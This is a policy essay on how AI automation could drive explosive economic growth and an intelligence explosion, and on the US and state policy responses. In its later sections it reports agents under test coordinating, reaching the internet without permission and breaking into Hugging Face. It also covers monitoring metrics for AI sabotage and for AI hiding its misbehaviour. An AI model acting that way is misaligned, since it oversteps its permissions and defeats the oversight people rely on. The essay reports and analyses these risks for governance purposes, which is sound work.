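# Governing an AI-driven explosion in economic growth and technology: the policy options

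## How AI could speed up growth, and where policy could act

Explosive growth means economic growth about ten times faster than today's. The world economy grows by roughly 3% a year, and writers on the subject often set the threshold at 30%. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it more precisely as gross world product, the inflation-adjusted output of all countries, exceeding its highest value in any earlier year by 30%. Growth is measured from the earlier peak so that a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't count.

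An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing 30% a year doubles in about 2.6. Over ten years, the first grows by a third and the second grows almost fourteenfold. The nearest modern precedent is China's catch-up boom, when the economy grew around 10% a year, and near 15% in single years.

Economists discuss such a figure only because of artificial intelligence (AI). In theories of growth, labour is the most important input, but an economy cannot make more of it by reinvesting its output, as it can with machines or power stations. AI systems that could do nearly any job would change that. A company could buy chips to run AI workers, then use the money they earned to buy more chips. Governments have never had to manage such a change, and the proposed policies range from letting growth go ahead to a treaty banning the research that would set it off.

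### From AI research to factories

The chain starts inside the companies that build AI, where AI systems take over a growing share of the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. The better systems then do more of the research, and do it faster. If this loop is strong enough, the result is an intelligence explosion, which packs years of AI progress into months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop and judges that it is not yet strong enough. Its authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies automating this research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. It uses a milder term, "self-sustaining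 acceleration", for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

The automated workforce could be very large. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), and a model uses about 500,000 of them on a task that would take one researcher a working day. From these figures, Chan and colleagues estimate that this capacity could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate relies on a guess that an expert-level AI system would cost no more to run than current systems do.

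AI improves through hardware (more and better chips) and software (better algorithms, data and training methods). Software progress speeds up first because a company can use an improved model in its own research almost at once, while better chips require manufacturing and construction that take years. AI research is also mostly digital work with clear measures of success, and AI companies have better data on their own workflows than on anyone else's. The longest delay in improving software is the training run, which can take three months or more.

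The automation spreads from AI research to research in general. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call this a technology explosion. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most because they need little beyond thought and simulation. Particle physics and drug development depend on slow or expensive experiments, so they would speed up least. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a lag of a few years between the growth in research effort and the resulting technology.

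Inventions raise output only once somebody builds them. In the last step, robots replace human hands and AI replaces human supervision, until factories can build more factories, along with the power plants and chips to run them. The pace then depends on how long construction takes. Leaving permits aside, a new power plant or high-tech factory takes about one to three years to build, and Tesla's Shanghai plant, an extreme case, took ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which automated factories can copy themselves in two years and devote three-quarters of their capacity to doing so. The stock of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, or 32% a year. That is just over the threshold for explosive growth, and it assumes construction times that industry already achieves. The whole economy would not grow that fast until such factories made up most of it, however, and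 people would have to help build the first robots.

The far end of the chain also feeds the beginning. New factories make chips for more AI research, and higher output pays for them.

### The returns to research effort

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. Even if AI researchers build better AI researchers, the speed-up could therefore fade quickly. For example, the first generation might double the performance of the second, but the second might improve the third only 1.5-fold.

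Economists describe the returns to research effort with a single number, r. If research effort grows at a steady rate, software quality grows r times as fast. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement expands the automated workforce by more than the next improvement requires, and slows if r is below 1.

Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality, A, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

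where E is effective research labour, λ measures how well extra researchers add to each other's work, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, the workforce grows in step with the software, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time only if λ is larger than β, and r is the ratio λ/β.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these averages, each doubling of software quality raises the pace of progress by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Software improvements alone now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Starting from that rate, progress would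 reach ten times today's pace after eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. These calculations assume full automation, a constant r, and no other bottleneck.

The date depends heavily on r. With β held at 1.01, the same calculation gives about two and a half years for r = 1.2 and under nine months for r = 1.9. The 90% intervals around the three estimates of r are wider still, at 0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7 and 1.07 to 3.2, so in two of the three subfields the record is compatible with a loop that fades. The formula also predicts infinite progress after about 19 months, when the ever-shorter doublings reach their limit, which is not credible. Chan and colleagues accept that such models break down in the limit and that r must eventually drop below 1 as progress nears physical limits. The worked case is therefore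 some evidence about the first few doublings, but very little about where the process would stop.

The estimates also have known biases. They cover years in which computing power grew fast too, and better chips may explain some of the improvement in software, which would make the true r lower. Most estimates leave out gains from post-training (further training of a finished model) and from better tools, which would make it higher. Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise, and want experiments to replace it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already concluded that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating software loop at roughly even, and it is hard to be much more confident on this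 evidence.

Another problem is counting better AI as more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, under a standard model that does this, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. Few people in the field would accept that. If numbers cannot replace talent, this approach overstates the value of cheaper copies of today's AI models and understates the value of smarter ones.

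### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues name four frictions: computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, processes that simply take time, and diminishing returns, which are a constraint if r is below 1.

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, compute would constrain progress, and the limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion would not be possible. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest runs by the same factor. The constraint is much looser if small experiments predict what will work at large scale, and researchers have already made such extrapolations from very small scales.

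The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* illustrates the size of the effect using ρ, economists' parameter for how far one input can replace another. A negative ρ means that output needs both inputs. If ρ is −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers working on today's chips would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold, which is still above the tenfold pace in the worked case. Epoch AI, whose argument the post quotes, knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research.

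The supply of internet text for training AI models will probably grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Companies now have models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer in seconds, and it should work for much of AI research. Checking an answer in biology may take much longer because it can require a laboratory experiment.

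Hard-to-automate tasks will limit how much AI speeds up research if people must still do part of the work and that part is slow to be automated. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly, the project would still go only ten times faster, because the last tenth would take as long as before. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and co-authors in which quick enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but they have no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate. Human oversight of the AI systems is an obvious candidate, and a government could require it.

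The main slow process is the training run, which limits the pace of progress if every real advance needs a new one. At ten times today's pace, each three-month run would have to produce about two and a half years' worth of progress at today's rate. Developers can improve the same model repeatedly after its main training, and better methods may shorten the runs, but it is unclear how much either can help.

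### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technological progress in general could speed up tenfold even if the software loop never takes off. They ask how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in ten years, and whether AI could supply it.

The estimate of how much research effort is needed assumes that, in the past, the world's research effort grew by about 4% a year and productivity, the usual measure of technology, by about 1.25%. It uses the same form of formula as the one for AI software, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. That makes r about 0.3 for the economy as a whole, so ideas get harder to find much faster there than in AI research. Because researchers duplicate each other's work, progress at ten times the normal rate initially takes about 21.5 times the research effort. Effort must then grow by 40% a year to maintain that rate.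 After a decade, it would have to be about 600 times its original level.

The supply-side estimate starts at parity, when AI systems can collectively do about as much research as all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect parity within two decades. Their conservative case assumes that a power shortage has stopped training runs from growing by then, and that there is no software feedback loop. Even so, better algorithms multiply AI research effort by 2.5 each year, and additional chips to run the models double it. Together, they increase research effort fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold over the decade. Under the formula, that increase produces more than 300 years of progress at the old rate.

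Research also needs laboratories and time, so MacAskill and Moorhouse cautiously raise the required increase to 10,000-fold. Their conservative case still exceeds this by a factor of a thousand. They conclude that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, and likely if there is no agreement to slow down.

The surplus looks overwhelming, but it depends on the formula relating research effort to progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the best objection in a footnote, where they credit it to the economist Philip Trammell. AI researchers would presumably do the easily divided work first, so each further million of them would have less to do except wait for experiments that must be run in sequence. Progress would then rise with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times the effort would give productivity growth of just under 20% a year, a little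 above the 15% they count as ten times normal, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that the case is no longer clear once that is included. The logarithmic formula seems at least as natural as the other for a workforce of that size, since no economy has come close to testing either.

### Whether output would follow

Fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would raise the growth that comes from technology tenfold, from 1.25% to 12.5% a year, which is still short of the 30% that counts as explosive growth. To reach 30%, the world would also need many more machines and AI workers, a step Erdil and Besiroglu examined. Their review describes the debate as it stood in 2023 and 2024.

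Erdil and Besiroglu start from AI that can do nearly every job. Output can then buy AI workers as well as machines, and those workers find new ideas. Given measured returns to research, growth accelerates as long as doubling all the machines and AI workers raises output by about 60% or more. Even without new ideas, growth could pass 30% a year if AI workers were cheap enough. Using a common estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of a human-equivalent AI worker at about $15,000, and found that a world saving a fifth of its income would pass that rate. If the brain performs ten times more computation than that, explosive growth looked unlikely at the chip prices of the time. Output could also make a single large jump, perhaps a hundredfold if AI took over 90% of tasks. The jump would have to be fast to count as explosive growth, since even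 a 10,000-fold rise spread over 80 years is only 12% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu weighed nine objections to this argument. They thought it unlikely that regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, unreliable AI or faulty statistics would block explosive growth. They thought it very unlikely that harder research, a preference for human-made goods, the record of earlier technologies or physical limits would do so. These small chances add up, though by less than if the objections were independent, so they concluded that explosive growth by the end of this century is about as likely as not, given near-complete automation. They considered any figure below 20% unreasonable. They gave no odds for the next ten years, the period most of the policy proposals are about.

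### Where policy can act

Policy can reach this chain at four points: the inputs, the research process, the deployment of AI, and the distribution of the gains.

Advanced AI needs a great many chips and a lot of electric power, and this large physical footprint makes it easier to regulate. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that governments could for some time enforce restrictions on training runs beyond about 10^27 operations, but that cheaper training would gradually weaken those restrictions. An intelligence explosion driven by software poses a different problem because it would run on chips that companies already own. Limiting new chips would slow it only if compute were the bottleneck.

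A government could act on the software loop most directly by regulating the research process. It could require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, demand human checks, or limit how quickly they scale up automated research. Chan and colleagues focus much of their advice on this process. But the research happens inside a few companies, often with models that nobody outside has seen. In the worked case, the whole acceleration also takes less time than many laws take to pass.

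Deployment is the use of AI in the wider economy. Rules that require a person to supervise AI in courtrooms or hospitals deliberately create tasks that are hard to automate. Such rules would have to cover many tasks to affect growth much. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, if people kept a quarter of all tasks, and those tasks were very hard to do without, output could still rise eightfold. Spread over more than eight years, that rise would average less than 30% a year, so broad rules might slow growth from explosive to very fast. Permit requirements for factories and power plants can similarly slow the growth of physical production. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a country that waived these requirements while others did not could soon hold most of the world's industry.

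Distribution concerns who gets the proceeds of growth. Most people now share in growth through wages. If AI does most of the work, income goes mainly to the owners of capital and land, and ownership is already far more unequal than income. Taxes, transfers and public ownership could change that without necessarily slowing growth. The same problem arises between countries. If two economies start out equal and one grows at 3% a year while the other grows at 30%, the slower one will have about a tenth of the other's output after ten years.

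## Let growth run and deal with problems as they come

The least demanding policy is to let companies build whatever AI they can, let growth follow, and repair any damage when it appears. Its supporters argue that faster growth brings wealth and cures sooner, that rules written before anyone knows the facts are usually wrong, and that a country that slows down alone will fall behind. Federal policy in the United States under President Donald Trump comes close to this approach.

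### The case for speed

Trump has described AI as potentially bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. In the G20's *AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), governments had the milder expectation that AI would raise productivity, speed up industrialisation and advance science. If research ran at ten times today's pace, a treatment that was thirty years away would arrive in three, and many people who would have died waiting for it would live. Medicine would probably speed up by less than that because its experiments are slow. But even if the gain were much smaller, delaying it by a year would mean that some people died who could have been treated.

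The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against early rules in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. It says that rules set in advance tend to be too prescriptive and to harm innovation, and that AI capabilities change quickly. It would rather have companies choose their own auditors than have the government license them.

Trump made the argument about national position on CBS's *60 Minutes* on 8 November 2026: "If we don't have it, China's going to have it" (quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*). The worry is reasonable, since a country left out of explosive growth would soon have a far smaller economy than its rival. However, the argument doesn't apply to a slowdown that China joined. The United States and China were already discussing how to warn each other of serious AI incidents, though that mechanism was not yet working in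 November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

### Executive Order 14409

In December 2025 Trump ordered work on a "minimally burdensome" national framework to override state AI laws that his administration considered restrictive, according to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*. The Justice Department then joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Pillsbury noted.

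In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, posed serious cybersecurity risks. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials began to talk publicly of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves new drugs. An early draft order proposed 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web. Trump scrapped the original in May after a dispute inside the White House and signed a weaker order on 2 June.

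That order is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In its first section, Trump credits America's lead partly to a refusal to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation". Much of the rest concerns defence against hacking. Agencies must harden government computer systems, set up a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities, and prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

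For new models, the order sets up a voluntary procedure:

- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities.
- A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
- If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

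Under Section 3(c), nothing in this procedure authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Congress could still pass a law requiring either. Lawyers at Linklaters also warned developers that a president can revise or repeal an executive order very easily.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026). Its history casts some doubt on the claim that early rules are usually wrong. Trump had rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on his first day back in office, in January 2025, yet some tasks in the new order resemble tasks in the old one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. At least part of Biden's order apparently proved useful once a dangerous model appeared.

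The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked for its release, arguing that Congress needs to see it while writing its own rules. The secrecy is a particular problem for this approach because it relies on learning from experience, which is hard if few people can see how the first attempt is going.

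### The White House Accord

In September several AI executives, led by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for the industry to "pace the frontier", or deliberately limit how fast the most capable models advance. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that a company can hold back by itself, but not that every company would do so in time.

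The White House's answer was closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. (The Associated Press later named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in place of Brockman.)

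Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator must each check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

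The Accord is voluntary and has no law behind it, so nobody can enforce it directly. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord also names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time".

The Cato Institute sees a possible indirect route through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices and might punish a company for breaking a public promise. That could work against a company that never hired an auditor. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the Accord's word, because nobody has defined how robust they must be.

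The commitments also don't limit the speed of development or how much AI research a company may automate. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### The Super Intelligence Force and the November remark

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) Its other leaders include the chairman of the FTC and the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff and has no regulatory powers of its own.

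The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government's role should be. It is also due to examine how companies report hacks and other AI incidents, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Clayton's starting point is close to Trump's. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

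Trump seemed to soften in the *60 Minutes* interview, days after his party lost both houses of Congress. He said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them, as long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But he had already said in mid-September that he was not against some guardrails, according to Duster (2026), in *Trump warns against slowing down AI*. By the next day he was calling a strong, smart president the only guardrail AI needs (Scribner, 2026).

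When asked who in the government would manage the risks, Trump named the Justice Department, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). He said officials there had heard that the head of a big AI company was doing something bad with AI, and had told him to get ready to go to jail. Trump gave neither the person's name nor the offence, so the story is hard to check, but the method he described was to wait for misconduct and then threaten prosecution.

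Congress may go further. Democrats take control in January 2027, and members of both parties have drafted bills that include mandatory incident reporting and continuous independent evaluation of frontier models. But they had not agreed on the core of a law by early December, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (CityNews, 2026).

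### Would an intelligence explosion come anyway?

In November 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith gave a different reason for not trying to prevent an intelligence explosion. He argued on his blog, Noahpinion, that an explosion will happen if one is possible, so the debate about whether one is near matters little for policy.

If AI begins to improve itself explosively at some level of capability, steady progress will eventually reach that level. Halving the pace would only delay this, for example from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith does not believe anyone could achieve one. He quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that advances in automation give such a competitive advantage that banning them only ensures "that someone else will get them first".

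Smith also doubts that a delay would make the explosion safe. Alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, would immediately fall behind a sudden leap in capability. A superintelligent AI would then determine its own alignment.

He would shift attention to the AI that ordinary, steady progress will produce. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving mathematics problems that no human expert had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. He expects that AI, if it keeps improving at this rate, will surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. He also expects its economic effects to come in bursts. Companies adopt a technology when it becomes useful enough to pay for itself, and productivity in that line of work then rises quickly for a short time, as it did with electrification.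 This suggests that policy should help one industry after another through abrupt change, whether or not an intelligence explosion ever happens.

Smith too easily dismisses the extra time a slowdown would provide. He is right that a slower approach still reaches the threshold, but two to five years is enough to pass laws, train inspectors or build secure data centres, all of which must be in place before an explosion starts. He also considers only a slowdown before the threshold, though limits on automated research could continue after it. In the earlier worked case, halving the speed of the loop throughout would increase the time needed to reach ten times today's pace from 17 months to almost three years.

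The threshold also depends partly on law. A law that required humans to do a tenth of the work would cap the speed-up at about tenfold, however good the AI became. Companies might break such a law or move abroad, and Vinge's point about competition applies fully here. Whether the cap would hold therefore depends on enforcement and on how rivals behave, which is less hopeless than assuming that whatever can happen will happen.

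Smith's argument also gives limited support to letting growth run. He thinks the world could bring about a slowdown if it were frightened enough, and that pacing might give alignment research time to catch up if progress stays steady, as he thinks it is now.

### Harms that arrive too fast to repair

Dealing with problems as they come works if somebody notices the harm, has time to respond, and can undo it or at least stop it from spreading. In an intelligence explosion, all of these conditions could fail.

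The most obvious difficulty is time. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to produce its report. If AI advanced at ten times today's pace, it would make more than three years' worth of progress at the current rate in that time, and the report's advice would be about systems several generations out of date.

The government might also miss the speed-up. The tests under Order 14409 measure cyber capabilities, and a model can be excellent at AI research without being unusually good at hacking. The 30 days of access come before a planned release to outside partners. If a company used its best model only internally, to build the next one, it would have no such release, and the access period might never start. The Accord covers models in training, but the reports go to the company's own board.

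Some harms cannot be repaired. AI executives themselves warn of very bad outcomes, and Amodei puts the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. These are opinions rather than measurements. But if people lost control of a superintelligent system, jailing those responsible would come too late, and the threat of jail would have done little to prevent an accident that nobody intended.

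Trump replies that such dangers are mostly imaginary. In September he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", and in November he said the risk was not nearly as real as people claim. He gave no evidence for either statement.

Others can point to how little has changed so far. In an earlier Noahpinion post, Smith observed that people live and work much as before, that AI has not disrupted employment significantly, and that productivity growth has been decent but not amazing. Another argument is that no AI could become superintelligent inside a data centre, because it would have to learn slowly from real-world problems. If so, the dangers would show up in ordinary use, with time to respond. But the economic record is weak evidence for this, because a software-driven intelligence explosion would begin inside AI companies, and daily life could look normal until it was well under way.

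Mythos is better evidence for the reply. Anthropic warned of the danger in April and limited the model to a small group of trusted partners. Trump signed his order about two months later, and officials reportedly finished the framework two months after that. No licensing law was necessary. But the response had time to work because the developer recognised the danger, announced it and held the model back. Engineers also know how to repair software vulnerabilities, which they can patch one by one. A less cautious company, or a danger that engineers couldn't patch, would be a much harder test of the policy.

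The Cato Institute also answers that the Accord's audits could find flaws before any harm occurs. That would help, and the audits would also give courts a way to distinguish recklessness from accident. But the objection still partly holds, because an audit prevents harm only if someone has decided beforehand what the auditor should look for and what the company must do if the auditor finds it.

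## Prepare now and act when the evidence comes

Much of the case for letting growth run is an argument against writing rules too early. Some writers accept that argument but think governments should prepare in the meantime. They would have governments put few limits on AI companies today, but build up the staff, information and legal powers needed to regulate quickly later.

### Radical optionality

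*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gave this strategy its name. It assumes that AI might bring a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. It also assumes that a technology with so many military uses will need some government oversight, and that the institutions that could provide it take years to build. If these assumptions are right, a government that waits for proof before preparing will have very little to act with when the proof comes.

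They agree with libertarians that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping that the personal computer made obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments, but it shows how quickly a fixed threshold in a statute can become outdated.

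So Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate, mainly by acquiring:

- information, through confidential company reports to a federal agency, public summaries of whatever is not sensitive, outside audits, and protection for employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law;
- staff, through higher pay, faster hiring and a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency;
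- flexible powers, such as letting an agency update the definition of a frontier model, or passing rules that take effect only once a specified condition is met;
- security, through government standards for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

Little of this work would fall on companies. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule in 2024, and Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

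Winter and Bullock's strategy is radical because it would have governments spend almost without limit on preparation. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worth funding if the other 5% improved the outcome of the most important invention in history. That argument would justify nearly any expense, so it can't help a government choose between them. Governments may also be shorter of skilled staff and legislative time than of money. Private AI salaries can be many times what governments pay, and a legislature can only handle so many bills.

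### Seeing inside the companies

Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend three priorities for policymakers: gaining visibility into automated AI research, developing ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society to adapt to one. The last two depend heavily on visibility because so much of this research happens out of public view.

They suggest requiring companies to report to governments and outside auditors. To judge whether an explosion is likely, a government would need to know how companies divide their research spending among people, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers. Those figures would allow a much better estimate of r than the public record does. To notice an explosion starting, it would need to know what share of research contributions comes from AI systems and how fast algorithms are improving. It would also need to know how companies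 supervise the AI systems they use internally and what has gone wrong with them.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for this. They single out four as promising candidates for confidential reporting to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry:

- Capital share is spending on computing as a percentage of all spending on AI research. It rises as a company replaces researchers with chips.
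- The distribution of computing power shows how much of it goes to each research activity. A shift towards running models internally suggests that AI is doing more of the work.
- Surveys of staff can show how far AI influences major decisions, such as which research to pursue or whether to start a training run.
- Subversion incidents are cases in which an AI system tried to sabotage real research or hide its own misbehaviour.

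None of these indicators means much alone. Capital share, for example, would also rise if a company bought a bigger cluster for its next training run. But if AI had a growing role in major decisions while more of its work turned out to be defective, that would be a serious warning.

Other metrics directly measure how well human supervision works. A company could instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a sealed copy of its research environment, then count how often its monitoring caught the sabotage. This wouldn't show whether the system would attempt sabotage unprompted. The company could also compare defects in past AI-written code that people reviewed closely with defects in code they hardly looked at.

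*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticizes the metrics for not specifying a value at which automation becomes excessive. Without one, a government could collect all 14 metrics and still not know when to act.

Reports from companies also need checking. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some AI companies, much as America's nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, according to CityNews. That is a reason to start audits while people can still understand most of what the models do.

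### What the law captures today

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal site Mondaq. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the California and New York laws, the European Union's AI Act and a proposed federal law treat internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company. Models used internally often have fewer safeguards than the public versions. Some comply with any request, and some can change the company's code or launch training runs. Yet most of this regulation borrows from product law, in which duties begin when a product goes on sale.

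The California and New York laws both require developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Developers must also report safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But Kwon and Casper found that some duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively", which neither law defines. Developers submit the summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law sets up an independent check. The laws also don't specify which changes to a model require an update between reports, although a company may retrain an internal model continuously.

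The EU's AI Act is less clear about whether it covers internal use. Kwon and Casper think it probably does, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and its research exemption covers only systems built and used solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open. Even if the Act applies, a developer must provide a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, the main document is a general safety framework. The developer also decides which changes in capability are large enough to require a new assessment.

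These laws can miss serious incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in isolation coordinated with each other, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, concluded that neither the California nor the New York law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. OpenAI published an account anyway, but a company with more to hide might not have.

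### Twenty-three measures worth taking anyway

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter calling for the government to build the ability to pace automated AI research. IFP responded in 2026 with 23 recommendations. It doesn't think the evidence justifies limits on this research yet, and it looked for low-regret policies, which would be worth adopting even if the research never became dangerous. It also ruled out policies that would slow the spread of existing AI, put cautious companies at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse.

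| Aim | Number of measures | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Voluntary publication of data on automated research; legal duties on risk plans, incidents, whistleblowers and the rules companies set for model behaviour |
| Government capacity | 3 | A larger federal AI centre, clearer roles for agencies, better intelligence on foreign AI |
| Risk planning | 1 | Guidelines, written in advance, for a sudden jump in capabilities |
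| Verification | 6 | Research, prizes and a pilot data centre for checking that others keep to an agreed limit |
| Resilience | 2 | Defences against cyberattacks and biological threats |
| The American lead | 7 | Export controls, protection against copying and theft, more electricity and data centres |
| International cooperation | 2 | Shared guidelines and preparation for verification, with China and among national AI institutes |

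The most important measure for this strategy is to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates frontier models. IFP wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year, and has previously recommended a staff of 184. CAISI would advise a senior White House or cabinet official directly, place its own staff inside frontier companies and pay for safety work there, such as by subsidising computing power for alignment teams. IFP also wants future executive orders to confirm the Commerce Department as the government's lead on frontier AI. Executive Order 14409 gives part of that role to the National Security Agency.

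CAISI would also write the guidelines for a sudden jump in capabilities. In them, it would define unacceptable risk, specify how much human oversight automated research needs, and plan how companies could move researchers and chips into safety work, defence and practical uses of AI. Nobody would have to follow the guidelines exactly. IFP thinks they would be useful mainly for making government and industry plan for the "day after".

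In biosecurity, IFP wants the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system. The system would add metagenomic sequencing to the agency's existing disease monitoring of travellers, wastewater and hospital patients. This method reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find a pathogen that nobody was looking for. The system would be useful in any pandemic, whether or not AI was involved.

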